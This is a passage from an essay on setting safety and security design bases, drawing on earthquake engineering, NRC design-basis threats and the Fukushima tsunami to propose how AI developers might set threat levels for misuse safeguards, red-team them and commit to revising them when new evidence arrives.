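The target should be stricter where failure does more harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company offers a model through accounts it monitors, so it can ban an attacker who gets past the safeguards. It also plans to release the model to some customers without monitoring, where a successful attacker could continue for months and do four times as much harm. To keep the expected harm equal, successful attacks on the second release must be a quarter as frequent. If the rate of attempts falls with the square of the effort (k = 2), the second release's safeguards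 must withstand twice the effort, so the threat level doubles. The threat level must rise further if the lack of monitoring attracts more attackers.

Uncertainty about the safeguards also raises the risk. If k is 2 and poor testing leaves β at 1.2 instead of 0.6, the factor exp(k²β²/2) rises from about 2 to 18. To meet the same target, the safeguards' median strength would have to be about three times as high, so a developer may find it cheaper to test more thoroughly.

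Nobody knows the attack rate or its slope well enough to derive a threat level this way, but New Zealand's procedure offers an alternative. A developer could propose a practical threat level, estimate the harm under a range of assumptions, and reject the level if too many of the estimates exceed the limit. Whoever sets the limit should do so before seeing the results, because otherwise they could easily choose one that the planned release already meets.

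Protecting against the derived threat level will sometimes cost more than a developer or regulator is willing to pay, as happened near California's faults. They should then state the higher risk they are accepting, as Luco, Liu and Rukstales proposed for buildings, rather than lower the threat level and leave the old target in the safety case.

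## Design-basis threats in nuclear security after 2001

Nuclear security planners have always had to set a threat level without knowing the attack rate. They describe an attacker instead of choosing a point on a hazard curve. The NRC has set design-basis threats this way since 1979, in the regulation 10 CFR 73.1. Plants must defend against these threats "with high assurance", in the words of NRC guidance.

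*Purpose and scope*, in the online edition of US federal regulations (eCFR), gives the current wording of the design-basis threat. It describes attackers who are well trained, are willing to kill or die, and know which equipment to destroy. They carry automatic weapons and explosives, and may come as one group or several. Someone inside may help them passively, by supplying information, or actively, by disabling alarms or joining the attack. The rule also covers vehicle bombs on land and water, internal threats and cyber attacks.

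The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC's) design-basis threat has no return period. The public text doesn't give the number of attackers, and the NRC keeps such details in restricted documents. The threat is less severe than the worst attack imaginable. *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, describes it as the threat that the NRC thinks plants must be ready for to protect the public adequately.

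### From intelligence to a threat statement

IAEA's *National Nuclear Security Threat Assessment, Design Basis Threats and Representative Threat Statements* (2021) sets out the process in five steps:

1. The government decides who is responsible for what.
2. Intelligence agencies, police, the regulator and others collect information on possible attackers, discard what is not credible, and record the motives, intentions and capabilities of the rest.
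3. A lead authority turns this assessment into a design-basis threat.
4. Each operator works out how such attackers might strike its own site, and designs protection against those scenarios.
5. The authorities review the assessment and the threat statement, for example every 12 to 18 months.

Most of the judgement comes in the third step. Officials first drop attackers who lack the ability to cause unacceptable harm, or who appear to have neither the motive nor the intention. They may not drop an attacker on the grounds that the plant's existing guards would win, since the operator could later remove those guards, arguing that the threat statement did not require them. Officials then group similar attackers into types. Each type must be a believable combination of attributes, so officials cannot just add together the most extreme attributes on record.

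Next they adjust the result for policy reasons. They tend to assume more capable attackers when evidence is thin, but may assume less capable ones to limit cost. Finally, they tailor the statement to particular sites and invite comments. The IAEA wants them to document their reasons for excluding any attacker, so that they can reconsider the exclusion if new information arrives.

The NRC's threat staff began developing a similar screening method in 1999. According to GAO, they consider what kind of group has used a weapon or tactic, how often, how stable the country was, and how well guarded the target was. Past frequency affects the decision, but the staff do not convert it into a yearly rate.

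Even counting past attacks requires judgement. When the NRC revised its rule, some members of the public argued that plants should have to withstand 19 attackers, the number of hijackers on 11 September 2001. The NRC replied in *Design Basis Threat* (2007) that one official report had described four separate but coordinated hijackings, while the FBI had described a single act by four teams. The largest attack on record therefore involved either about five people or 19, depending on whether the hijackings count as four attacks or one.

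Screening methods by past use can also miss new ones, much as seismologists missed the Northridge fault. The NRC added vehicle bombs to the design-basis threat only after the 1993 World Trade Center bombing and a vehicle intrusion at a nuclear plant the same year. The IAEA advises authorities to consider credible capabilities that nobody has yet demonstrated.

### The revision after 11 September 2001

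The NRC sent a draft of a tougher design-basis threat to the industry and other interested parties in January 2003. On 29 April it ordered plants to defend against the final version, which included more attackers, more types of weapon and a larger vehicle bomb. Plants had until October 2004 to put the new security in place. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade group, put the cost of all the industry's security improvements since the 2001 attacks at more than $1.2 billion.

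GAO compared the staff's drafts with the final version:

| Element | Industry's objection | Staff's final recommendation | Commissioners' decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | None reported | An increase, to within the range of most known terrorist cells | Accepted |
| Vehicle bomb | Too unlikely, and some sites lacked room for barriers | Reduced to the size that industry proposed | Accepted |
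| Weapons | Too expensive to defend against, or typical of an enemy state | Several removed | Two more removed |
| Violent insider | No cost-effective defence | Kept | Kept, but plants could reduce the likelihood by screening and monitoring staff |

GAO found the process generally logical, but the threat analysts had collected the industry's comments while still assessing the threat. This made it appear that the NRC had based some changes on what plants could afford. NRC officials said they had based the changes on further analysis of the intelligence and of what defences were reasonable.

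The commissioners then removed two weapons despite their staff's strong evidence for including them. One had turned up in weapons caches in the United States, and the other appeared in captured terrorist training videos and was easy to obtain. GAO accepted that commissioners may decide what a private security force can reasonably be expected to defend against, but objected that they had no explicit criteria for doing so. NRC officials answered that detailed criteria would limit the commissioners' discretion.

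When analysts weigh cost while assessing a threat, they mix the estimate with the decision, which Cornell warned against in 1968. Commissioners can openly drop a weapon from the design-basis threat because of cost without changing the estimate. The NRC later adopted part of this separation. According to a GAO follow-up, its threat analysts now give senior managers an initial assessment before taking any role in collecting comments, and another branch evaluates the comments first.

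In 2005 Congress told the NRC to revise the public rule and to consider 12 factors, including suicide attacks, several coordinated teams and threats from the air. The final rule took effect in April 2007. It made the general features of the 2003 orders permanent and added cyber attacks, but did not require plants to defend against aircraft.

### Attacks that operators need not stop

The law also limits what American nuclear plants must protect against. Under the NRC's *Attacks and destructive acts by enemies of the United States*, a licence applicant need not provide measures specifically to protect against attacks by the country's enemies. The NRC's *Attacks and destructive acts* (2007), which covers newer kinds of licence, defines the attacker as "an enemy of the United States, whether a foreign government or other person". The exclusion dates from 1967, when officials had in mind a possible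 Cuban attack on a plant in Florida.

The words "or other person" leave it unclear which attackers the exclusion covers. In 2003 the NRC did not use the exclusion to exempt plants from defending against al Qaeda. But the industry argued that certain weapons were typical of an enemy of the United States, and one commissioner gave the same reason for removing two of them. The commission asked its lawyers to write a paper, for its approval, on how to tell when an attack falls under the exclusion. The lawyers wrote an analysis but did not submit it for approval.

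The US federal government, working with state and local police, is mainly responsible for stopping attacks that the design-basis threat excludes. The IAEA recommends that every government set a level of attacker capability above which it takes the lead, and plan its response with the operator. The operator may still have to help. American plants, for example, must take readily available measures to limit the damage from an airborne attack, though they need not be able to stop one. An AI developer that excludes state attackers from its policy would need a similar agreement with a government, because otherwise nobody would be responsible for stopping them.

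The boundary may soon move again. In June 2026, the NRC proposed new security rules that keep the design-basis threat but drop the minimum of ten armed responders at each plant (NRC, 2026). Plants could rely on the police for some of their armed response, or for all of it with the commission's approval. They would also hold two tactical drills a year instead of four. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said the old rules reflected "the threats and technologies of the past". The NRC expects the package, which also covers matters such as drug testing, to save $561 million to $1.01 billion over 30 years.

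The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, objects in *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) that police may arrive late and lack the training to fight such attackers. The NRC's mock attacks could help settle this, but they did not directly test the police response when GAO reviewed them in 2006. The proposal was apparently still pending in late October. *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) described a different rule as the first major change to reactor regulations completed under the same executive order.

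### Attackers who respond to defences

The main objection to copying seismic practice is that attackers, unlike earthquakes, may change their plans when the defences change.

Suppose ten groups a year attack a hypothetical site with two entrances. Eight choose the front and two choose the back, and one attack in ten succeeds at either entrance, so the site should expect one successful attack a year. The operator then strengthens the front so that only one attack in a hundred succeeds there. The expected number of successes would fall to 0.28 a year (8 × 0.01 + 2 × 0.1) if the groups kept to their old routes, but would stay at one (10 × 0.1) if they all moved to the back.

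The seismic calculation assumes that strengthening a structure does not change how often each event occurs. Applying that assumption to the two entrances would make it appear that the operator had reduced risk by 72 percent, when no such reduction had occurred.

The US National Research Council made a similar criticism in 2008, in *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment: A Call for Change*. The department had divided a biological attack into a long sequence of steps and asked experts for the probability of each, including the terrorists' own choices, such as which pathogen to use. The committee objected that intelligent opponents would take the defences into account when making these choices. It wanted models in which the attacker chooses whichever option best serves their aims.

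Ezell and colleagues responded in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (2010) that a probability of attack can express the defender's uncertainty about an attacker's choice without implying that the attacker chooses at random. Even poor absolute numbers may help a government rank risks and decide where to spend money first. Models of intelligent attackers have the same problem, because they need assumptions about what the attackers want and know.

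In *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (2011), Brown and Cox argued that even unbiased, well-calibrated experts can give misleading probabilities, because attackers act on their own information. For example, a defender might reasonably see a 5 percent chance that a lock has a serious flaw, and so rate that door as an unlikely route. An attacker who has tested the lock and found the flaw will use that door. Brown and Cox recommended choosing defences that remain effective across the different probabilities attackers might act on.

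Ezell and colleagues are right that a ranking can be useful, but it may become wrong once the operator acts on it. The front entrance carried 80 percent of the risk and deserved to rank first until the operator strengthened it. If the attackers then moved to the back, the back carried all of the risk, and an operator who had spent the whole budget according to the original ranking would have gained nothing.

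### Frequencies for attackers, tests for routes

The operator in this example can still use the total of ten groups a year. Even if it doesn't know which entrance they will choose, the number of successful attacks a year should not exceed ten times the success rate at the weaker entrance. That limit stays at one a year when only the front is stronger, and falls to 0.1 when attacks at both entrances succeed only one time in a hundred. It overstates the risk if attackers choose the stronger entrance, and understates it if there is a third way in.

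An estimate of how often a broad class of attackers will strike is therefore easier to justify than an estimate of how likely they are to use a particular route. The size of terrorist cells, for instance, probably changes more slowly than the routes they choose. But the frequency of attacks can also change. Strong defences may deter some attackers or send them to another target, so an estimate for a whole industry should be steadier than one for a single site.

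Nuclear security already treats attackers separately from their routes, with a threat statement that describes who might attack and what they can do, and operators who each work out how those attackers might attack their site. In the NRC's mock attacks, a professional team tries to reach vital equipment using no more people, weapons or explosives than the design-basis threat allows. If the team is free to look for the weakest route, nobody has to estimate how likely each route is. Since April 2026, plants have had a larger part in designing these exercises, although the NRC still reviews and approves the scenarios. Before that change, GAO saw a mock attack in which guards may have learned the plan in advance.

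An AI developer could do the same. It would estimate how many novices or funded groups attempt serious misuse each year and how much effort they make. It would then give a red team the same resources as these attackers and let it choose the method. If the red team succeeds, the developer should not lower its risk estimate just because the method seems obscure, since attackers who learn of it will have good reason to use it.

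The threat statement also needs rechecking when defences change. The IAEA calls for an early review after any event that significantly changes the threat, at home or abroad, and after facility changes that could alter the consequences of an attack. It also suggests agreeing in advance on extra measures for periods of heightened threat, because a full reassessment takes time.

AI models change too quickly for a developer to review its threat level only every 12 to 18 months. The developer should also review it when changing a safeguard, when someone publishes a way around one, and when a competitor strengthens its own protection, because attackers the competitor turns away may come to the developer instead.

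## 2011: Tohoku and the tsunami that exceeded Fukushima's design basis

Reviewing a design basis does little good unless somebody acts on the result. In 2008, engineers at the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) learned that a tsunami might rise well above the ground level of its Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. TEPCO asked for more research and kept the plant's existing design height for tsunamis. That research was unfinished when a tsunami flooded the plant on 11 March 2011 and three reactors melted down.

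### The earthquake that forecasters left out

Official forecasters expected earthquakes off north-east Japan. *The Fukushima accident was preventable* (Synolakis and Kânoğlu, 2015) cites a 2009 report that gave a 99 percent chance of an earthquake of about magnitude 7.5 off Miyagi, the prefecture north of Fukushima, between 2010 and 2040. The report also gave an 80 to 90 percent chance of one of about magnitude 7.7 close to where the 2011 earthquake began.

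The Tohoku earthquake had a magnitude of 9.0. Each unit of magnitude means about 32 times as much energy, so Tohoku released about 180 times as much as a magnitude 7.5 earthquake. It broke a stretch of the plate boundary about 500 km long and 200 km wide. The earthquake and tsunami killed more than 15,000 people. Lay and Kanamori (2011), in *Insights from the great 2011 Japan earthquake*, called the earthquake a "terrible surprise" for geophysicists.

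Part of the mistake was how engineers divided up the sea floor. In February 2002 the Japan Society of Civil Engineers published a method for estimating tsunamis at nuclear plants. It split the area off eastern Japan into eight segments and gave each a maximum earthquake taken from past events. This in effect assumed that segments break separately. When several break at once, more of the fault moves, usually by a greater distance, and the earthquake is larger. The seismologist Ando had argued in 1975, from the history of a trench further south-west, that large earthquakes on the same plate boundary vary in size and that the last one may not be the largest possible. Synolakis and Kânoğlu counted 369 papers that had cited Ando by the end of 2010.

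The record was also short, because seismometers date only from the 1880s. If a plate boundary produces a magnitude 9 earthquake once every 1,000 years on average (a made-up rate for illustration), the chance that 130 years of records contain none is exp(−0.13), or 88 percent.

A theory seemed to explain why the short record for north-east Japan contained no magnitude 9 earthquakes. In 1980, Ruff and Kanamori compared the world's subduction zones, where one plate slides beneath another, and found earthquakes of that size only where a young plate was sinking quickly. This was plausible because young plates are warmer and more buoyant, so they should press harder against the plate above, and faster movement should add friction. The plate beneath north-east Japan is old, so it did not fit the pattern. But the theory rested on the same short record, and in 2004 an earthquake of about magnitude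 9.15 struck off Sumatra, where the sinking plate is also old. *Superquakes and Supercycles* (Goldfinger, Ikeda and colleagues, 2013) notes that scientists had thought neither Sumatra nor north-east Japan capable of much more than magnitude 8.4. It adds that the relationship with plate age and speed has many exceptions and may not be valid.

Newer measurements supported the same conclusion. Scientific American's *Japan's Giant Shock Rattles Ideas about Earthquake Behavior* describes surveys showing that the crust near Sendai was accumulating strain faster than recent earthquakes could have relieved it.

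### How TEPCO set and reset the design height

| Date | Basis for the estimate | Tsunami height at Fukushima Daiichi |
|---|---|---|
| 1960s | The 1960 Chilean tsunami, as measured at a nearby port | 3.1 m |
| 2002 | The civil engineers' method | 5.7 m |
| Spring 2008 | The government's long-term earthquake assessment | Up to 15.7 m |
| 2008 | A model of the tsunami of AD 869 | 8.7 to 9.2 m |
| 2009 | The civil engineers' method with new sea-floor and tide data | 6.1 m |
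| 11 March 2011 | The actual tsunami | About 13 to 15 m, depending on the source |

The original application gave the design-basis tsunami height as 3.122 m. This figure came from a tsunami caused by one of the largest known earthquakes, on the far side of the Pacific, yet TEPCO did not consider a similar earthquake close to Japan. TEPCO also cut the bluff at the site from about 30 m down to 10 m, which made it easier to bring in equipment and pump seawater. Building closer to bedrock reduced the shaking the reactors would face, but the lower elevation left them more exposed to tsunamis.

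The civil engineers' 2002 method assumed that no tsunami-generating earthquake would occur off Fukushima. But in July of that year, the government's earthquake research headquarters published a long-term assessment concluding that an earthquake of about magnitude 8 could occur anywhere along the Japan Trench, including off Fukushima, and cause a large tsunami.

In 2006 the regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), told operators to check their plants against new guidelines, which covered even very unlikely tsunamis. According to *TEPCO and its governance* (Okuyama, 2026), which draws on court records, TEPCO's civil engineers decided around December 2007 to adopt the long-term assessment, and a subsidiary calculated that water could reach 15.7 m. Synolakis and Kânoğlu give 8.4 to 10.2 m for a 2008 calculation from the same assessment. They may be quoting the water level near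 the shore, while 15.7 m is how high the water would run up on land.

The engineers began studying a breakwater and a seawall. On 31 July 2008 Sakae Muto, second in command of the nuclear division, decided to ask the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to study the long-term assessment, and to keep the existing design height until the society had finished. One of the engineers, Makoto Takao, later testified that he "lost heart". Another expected the study to confirm the threat of a large tsunami, because he knew of no technical evidence against the assessment. The head of the engineers working on this question saw Muto's decision as "buying time".

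Evidence about the Jogan tsunami of 869 was accumulating too. A 1974 Soviet catalogue had cited 19 studies of it and put the earthquake at about magnitude 8.6. According to a timeline from Nuclear Engineering International, TEPCO made preliminary calculations about Jogan in December 2008, and the seismologist Kenji Satake explained his research on it to NISA the following February. TEPCO searched for sand that old tsunamis might have left and found some north of the plant, up to 4 m above sea level, but changed nothing as a result. A lack of old flood damage at the plant proved little, because a high cliff had stood there.

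TEPCO responded to the 6.1 m estimate by raising the motors of some cooling pumps, but it did nothing to keep water out of the emergency generators. In July 2009 the civil engineers tried to set up a team from several departments to plan for a larger tsunami. A manager asked whether they could really expect busy manufacturers to work on a problem with no settled water level. The study Muto had requested was supposed to settle that level, so waiting for the study also delayed the other work.

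Japan's parliamentary inquiry found that TEPCO had also postponed its deadline for the wider safety check from June 2009 to January 2016 (National Diet of Japan, *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission*, 2012). TEPCO did so on its own, and NISA failed to follow up.

On 3 March 2011, eight days before the earthquake, staff from TEPCO and other utilities met government officials who were updating the long-term assessment. The draft warned that huge tsunamis had struck the coast repeatedly. TEPCO asked for different wording, and by 8 March the officials had added that there were too few data to tell whether earthquakes like Jogan recurred.

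### Two cliff edges

In 2008, Muto saw TEPCO's hazard curve for tsunamis. On that curve, a tsunami would exceed the design height about once in 1,000 years and 10 m once in tens of thousands of years. By late 2010, TEPCO's engineers may have known of an estimate that a tsunami would exceed 10 m slightly less than once in 10,000 years. Okuyama compares this estimate with a common rule in nuclear design that lets engineers ignore events rarer than once in a million years.

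The curve mattered because the plant had two cliff edges, heights beyond which slightly more water would do much more damage. A tsunami a metre above the design height of about 6 m would have disabled the pumps that carried heat from the reactors to the sea, so a 9 m tsunami would have caused a serious emergency. At 11 m, a metre above the ground the buildings stood on, water would have entered them and cut off the electricity needed to control the reactors, making a meltdown close to certain.

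On 11 March the earthquake cut the plant's outside power, and the emergency diesel generators started as designed. The tsunami peaked about 50 minutes later. It disabled 12 of the 13 generators, many of them in basements, and flooded seawater pumps, the switchgear that distributes power, and the batteries at several reactors. Workers connected car batteries to read the plant's instruments. The cores of Units 1, 2 and 3 overheated and melted, and about 150,000 people had to leave their homes.

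The spare generators gave little protection because the same water reached nearly all of them. Treating their failures as independent would therefore understate the risk of losing them all in a flood. For example, if 12 generators each had an independent 10 percent chance of failing (an invented figure), all 12 would fail together about once in a trillion attempts. The IAEA's *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident* (2015) describes the flooding as a common cause failure, which defeated three levels of protection at once. Flooded switchgear made recovery harder, because even a working generator needs a way to deliver its power.

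Although the shaking exceeded the design level, the IAEA found no sign that it had significantly damaged safety equipment. The agency credited conservative earthquake design and noted that the plant had no comparable margin against floods. The parliamentary inquiry, however, thought the earthquake might have caused a small coolant leak at Unit 1, in a place inspectors could not reach.

TEPCO could have made the second cliff edge less severe without building a seawall. Okuyama lists watertight doors, higher air intakes and portable power supplies, none of which require agreement on the largest possible tsunami. If water exceeds 10 m once in 10,000 years and always causes a meltdown, flood-proofing that prevents nine out of ten of these meltdowns would cut their rate to one in 100,000 years, which was roughly the regulator's goal for failures of the containment vessel.

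Another company did some of this at Tokai Daini, about 100 km to the south. Between December 2008 and September 2009, it fitted tsunami protection to buildings for 33 million yen, or about $350,000. The 2011 tsunami did not reach the plant's critical buildings, so it never tested that work. A wall around the seawater pumps mattered more, which the company had raised to 6.1 m only two days before waves of 5.4 m arrived.

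### Why Onagawa stood higher

The Onagawa plant, run by Tohoku Electric, was the closest to the earthquake and faced waves of about 13 m. In 1968, while the company was preparing to apply for a licence, a committee of its civil engineers interviewed local people and examined the tsunamis of 1896 and 1933. This evidence suggested a maximum of about 3 m, close to TEPCO's figure. But the committee also considered the tsunamis of 869 and 1611, and although it did not know how high either had reached at the site, it set the ground level at 14.8 m.

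Tohoku Electric continued to check its estimates of tsunami height. A model of the 1611 tsunami later gave 9.1 m, and a 2002 study gave 13.6 m, still below the site's ground level. The 2011 earthquake lowered the ground by a metre, leaving the site about 0.8 m above the waves. Water entered a basement through a pump conduit, but the plant kept one of its five outside power lines and some of its generators, and shut down safely.

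The Onagawa engineers allowed for two old disasters that they could not measure, with no better theory of earthquakes than anyone else had, whereas TEPCO in effect gave such evidence no weight until someone could turn it into an agreed model. The Onagawa engineers were also lucky, because a tsunami one metre higher would have reached their site.

TEPCO had its own warning in 2007, when an earthquake shook its Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant, on Japan's west coast, harder than the design allowed for. The earthquake also broke an underground fire-fighting pipe, and water from it flooded the Unit 1 reactor building. TEPCO therefore knew that a natural hazard could exceed a design basis and that water could get into a reactor building. The IAEA also points to floods at a French plant in 1999 and an Indian plant in 2004.

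### Unforeseeable, or foreseen and not acted on

Japan's higher courts have mostly accepted that the tsunami was unforeseeable. In March 2025, the Supreme Court upheld the acquittal of Muto and another former executive on criminal negligence charges (Newsday, 2025). It found that the 2002 assessment was not reliable enough for them to predict a tsunami of that size. Three months later, the Tokyo High Court overturned a 2022 ruling that had ordered four former executives to pay TEPCO 13.3 trillion yen. The lower court had considered the assessment scientifically reliable, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

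An Osaka court has also doubted that regulating TEPCO would have prevented the accident. On 2 September 2026, it ordered TEPCO to pay some evacuees a total of about 90 million yen but rejected their claim against the government for that reason, according to a Xinhua news report (张, 2026, *日本一法院判决东电赔偿福岛核事故避难者*).

The parliamentary inquiry took the opposite view, calling the accident "manmade" and its direct causes foreseeable. Synolakis and Kânoğlu agree that it was preventable. So does the Carnegie Endowment (2012), which argued that the plant would have survived if TEPCO had upgraded its design to follow best safety practice.

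Some of this disagreement comes from treating the earthquake and the flood as one event. Few people expected a magnitude 9 earthquake off Fukushima, but in TEPCO's calculation, a magnitude 8.3 earthquake was enough to produce a tsunami about as high as the one that struck the plant.

The design basis was too low even if the executives deserved acquittal. A criminal court decides whether particular people should have foreseen a disaster clearly enough to deserve punishment, while an engineer decides whether the chance of one is high enough to justify protection. TEPCO's own estimate of one in 1,000 years implied a 4 percent chance of exceeding the design height within 40 years.

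The 15.7 m result looks more decisive in hindsight than it was, because another model gave about 9 m. A seawall might not have been finished in the 31 months between Muto's decision and the tsunami. Watertight doors could have been, judging by Tokai Daini, though they might not have held against several metres of water carrying debris. But on the question of design, the evidence favours the view that TEPCO had enough warning to act. Even the 9 m estimate was well above the design height, and one of Muto's subordinates told prosecutors that managers had no particular scientific grounds for overruling the engineers.

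### Agreeing on a response before the evidence arrives

It was reasonable to ask for more research, but it was a mistake to keep the old design height in the meantime with no firm end date and no extra protection. TEPCO avoided the cost of acting on the new estimate, and people near the plant bore the risk that it was right.

An AI developer should therefore commit in its safety case to what new evidence will force it to revise its threat level, by what date, and how it may operate the model until then. In a hypothetical case, a developer's threat level is 100 hours of skilled effort, and it expects one attempt a year to exceed that. It could agree to the following terms before release:

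- **Evidence:** a documented estimate, from a qualified analyst inside or outside the company, of at least five such attempts a year.
- **Deadline:** 14 days for an independent reviewer to look for a disqualifying error, then 60 days to revise the threat level and retest the safeguards.
- **Operation meanwhile:** only customers whose identity the developer has verified may use the model's riskiest abilities.
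- **If the deadline passes:** the developer must use the higher estimate until someone refutes it.

A rule like the last one would have made 15.7 m TEPCO's working figure if the study had missed a deadline in, say, mid-2009. The other departments would then have had the water level they needed to start planning.

Evidence short of proof has to be enough to trigger a revision, because experts can take years to agree. This will cause false alarms. If five analysts each have a 10 percent chance a year (again an invented figure) of producing a mistaken estimate that gets past the reviewer, the developer faces a 41 percent chance of at least one needless revision a year. The temporary restrictions therefore need to be light enough to tolerate, just as watertight doors cost less than a seawall. The IAEA concluded from the accident that operators must promptly correct a weakness or compensate for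 it.

A developer could also undermine the commitment by choosing a trigger it never expects to meet, or by postponing the deadline as TEPCO did. An outside body should approve the terms and any extension, with the reasons made public. It should also be able to start the countdown to the deadline without a listed trigger, since the most important evidence may be of a kind nobody thought to list.

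## 2011 to 2026: new rules, disputed hazard maps and the Hamaoka fraud

After the Fukushima accident, regulators in Japan and the United States required nuclear operators to reassess their hazards and provide some protection against events more severe than their plants' design basis.

### Walls for one tsunami, evacuation for another

In September 2011, an expert panel advising the Japanese government proposed that coastal towns plan for two sizes of tsunami. A Level 1 tsunami comes about once every several decades to a century, and towns build seawalls to stop it. A Level 2 tsunami is the largest that scientists consider possible on that coast, and may come once in several centuries or more. Towns plan evacuation routes, tall shelters and limits on building near the shore instead of trying to keep it out, and they accept that they will lose property.

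A wall high enough to stop the largest tsunami would be very expensive and would cut a fishing town off from the sea. But a town that builds only for Level 1 has to expect a tsunami to overtop its wall eventually. A wall just high enough for the 100-year tsunami has a 39 percent chance of being overtopped within 50 years.

The panel also wanted walls that would stay up after water flowed over them. In 2011, overflowing water dug out the ground behind many seawalls, which then fell over and left the towns with no barrier. Strengthening the landward side does not let a wall hold back higher water, but it makes the damage increase less abruptly once water flows over the top.

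Level 2 planning depends on people evacuating, and a high wall may make them less likely to leave. The tsunami came over the 10-metre walls that the town of Taro was known for, and survivors said that some of those who died had trusted the walls.

### Stricter standards for Japan's reactors

Japan's new regulator, the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), wrote the nuclear standards of July 2013, which require plants to withstand very rare earthquakes and tsunamis. Hiramatsu, Ota and colleagues, who work for the NRA, list the standards' separate articles on earthquakes, tsunamis, equipment for accidents beyond the design basis, and "specialized safety facilities". These facilities include a backup control room, so that staff can still cool a reactor after a deliberate aircraft crash.

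The standards apply to existing plants, unlike the rules that followed Northridge, and the NRA has enforced at least one of their deadlines. Operators had five years from the approval of their construction plans to finish the specialised facilities. In 2019 the NRA refused to extend that deadline, and in March 2020 Kyushu Electric had to shut down a reactor at Sendai because its facility was not ready.

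In Japan, operators must calculate shaking from known sources near the site and also allow for earthquakes from unidentified sources, as Wu, Mamada and colleagues explain in *Research on methodological improvement of near-source seismic hazard analysis*. They do not choose the design shaking from a hazard curve and only have to "reference" the probability of exceedance. Chubu Electric's slides for its Hamaoka plant cover that probability in the last of six chapters, after the company has set the design motion. The design level therefore depends on many choices about faults and simulations, which the hazard curve only checks afterward.

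### New hazard estimates and portable pumps in the United States

In March 2012 the NRC told every American plant to recalculate its earthquake and flood hazards with current data and methods. At many plants in the central and eastern states, the new earthquake motion exceeded the design motion at some frequencies. A plant can be stronger than its design requires, so the NRC did not conclude that these plants were unsafe. It asked a minority of them for a full risk calculation.

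The 2011 earthquake at Mineral, Virginia, shook the nearby North Anna plant at about twice its design acceleration for structures on rock. Inspectors found little damage, and the reactors restarted within three months. The strong shaking was brief, though, so the plant's survival is weaker evidence of how it would fare in a longer earthquake with the same peak acceleration.

The NRC also ordered plants to prepare for events beyond their design basis. The industry responded with FLEX, a set of portable pumps, generators, hoses and cables. In an emergency, staff first use installed equipment that still works, such as batteries, then connect the portable equipment, and finally call for more from two national depots in Memphis and Phoenix. A plant usually keeps one more set of the main equipment than it has reactors, and may store the sets separately so that a single event is less likely to destroy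 them all.

FLEX does not require anyone to predict which event will exceed the design basis, because a reactor that has lost power needs water and electricity whether the cause was a flood, an earthquake or something nobody thought of. It therefore partly addresses the problem of hypotheses missing from a logic tree.

The NRC made these measures permanent in 2019, in the regulation 10 CFR 50.155. Its staff had wanted plants to protect the portable equipment against the newly calculated hazards, but the commissioners voted three to two to require protection only against the hazards in each plant's original design basis. They left the rest to site-by-site reviews. The two dissenters had the better argument, because a pump meant for floods beyond the design basis is of little use if the same flood reaches the shed where it is stored. Many plants had already allowed for the higher hazards voluntarily,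 but the rule does not require this.

The rule may change, because a presidential order in May 2025 required the NRC to rewrite its regulations within 18 months. That order also led to the security changes proposed in June 2026.

### Do hazard maps fail?

The American review was based on the assumption that a new hazard estimate is better than an old one, but some seismologists thought that no such estimate deserved much trust. In *Why earthquake hazard maps often fail and what to do about it* (2012), Stein, Geller and Liu pointed out that the earthquakes in Wenchuan, China, in 2008, Haiti in 2010 and Tohoku in 2011 all struck places that maps had shown as relatively safe. They blamed the maps' failures on wrong physics, wrong assumptions, poor data and sometimes bad luck. They wanted mapmakers to test their maps against crude alternatives, such as a map that shows the same hazard everywhere.

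Hanks, Beroza and Toda replied the same year, in *Have Recent Earthquakes Exposed Flaws in or Misunderstandings of Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis?*, that the critics had misread the probabilities. If a 475-year map is correct, shaking should exceed the mapped level at about a tenth of sites in 50 years, so an exceedance does not by itself show that the map is wrong. They also distinguished the method from its inputs, arguing that Cornell's calculation can be sound even if someone enters a maximum magnitude that is too low.

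In a paper printed in 2017, Mulargia, Stark and Geller attacked the method itself. They argued that nobody knows of a mechanism that would give earthquakes stable odds, as dice have, and that the weights in a logic tree are opinions, so multiplying them by frequencies produces a number that only looks like a frequency. They concluded that no existing method gives reliable estimates of earthquake hazard. In their view, choosing a safety level is a political decision, and officials have to take responsibility for events that exceed it.

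Hanks and colleagues are right that one exceedance proves little, but Tohoku was more than bad luck, because official forecasts had left out earthquakes of that size. Their distinction between method and inputs is also less useful to a town than to a seismologist, because the town receives only the finished map. If the map's defenders can attribute every miss to chance or a faulty input, no outcome can count as evidence against it. Mulargia and colleagues, however, do not offer a better way to compare sites. Somebody still has to decide whether a building in Oakland needs to be stronger than one in New York, and a rough hazard curve at least shows the reasons for the decision.

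### Why a 475-year map is hard to test

Suppose a map gives the 475-year shaking for one town. If the map is right, the town has a 90 percent chance of seeing no stronger shaking in 50 years. If the true return period is only 95 years, the chance is still 59 percent. Fifty years without stronger shaking therefore barely distinguishes an accurate map from one whose return period is wrong by a factor of five.

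A tester can check a map against many towns at once instead of waiting centuries. With 100 towns that shake independently, a correct map predicts 10 exceedances in 50 years, give or take about 3. If the true rate is double, the expected number is 19, so the test would probably reveal the error.

Real towns don't shake independently, because one earthquake can affect a whole region. Suppose the 100 towns form ten groups of ten, and every town in a group exceeds its level in the same earthquake. The expected number is still 10, but the typical scatter rises from 3 to 9.5. A count of 20 would require strong earthquakes in only two groups, which is not surprising, so the tester would again need centuries of records.

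Brooks, Stein and Spencer (2016) compared Japan's national hazard maps with 510 years of recorded shaking. They first checked whether shaking had exceeded the mapped level at the predicted fraction of sites. The official maps did worse on this test than both a uniform map and maps with randomly shuffled hazard values. They then compared the strongest shaking at each site with the mapped value, and on this test the official maps did better than both alternatives.

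The two results are compatible because a uniform map can have the right total number of exceedances and still put nearly all of them in the wrong places. The second test therefore matters more to someone deciding where to strengthen buildings. But it was easy in one respect, because the mapmakers already knew about many of the earthquakes in the record.

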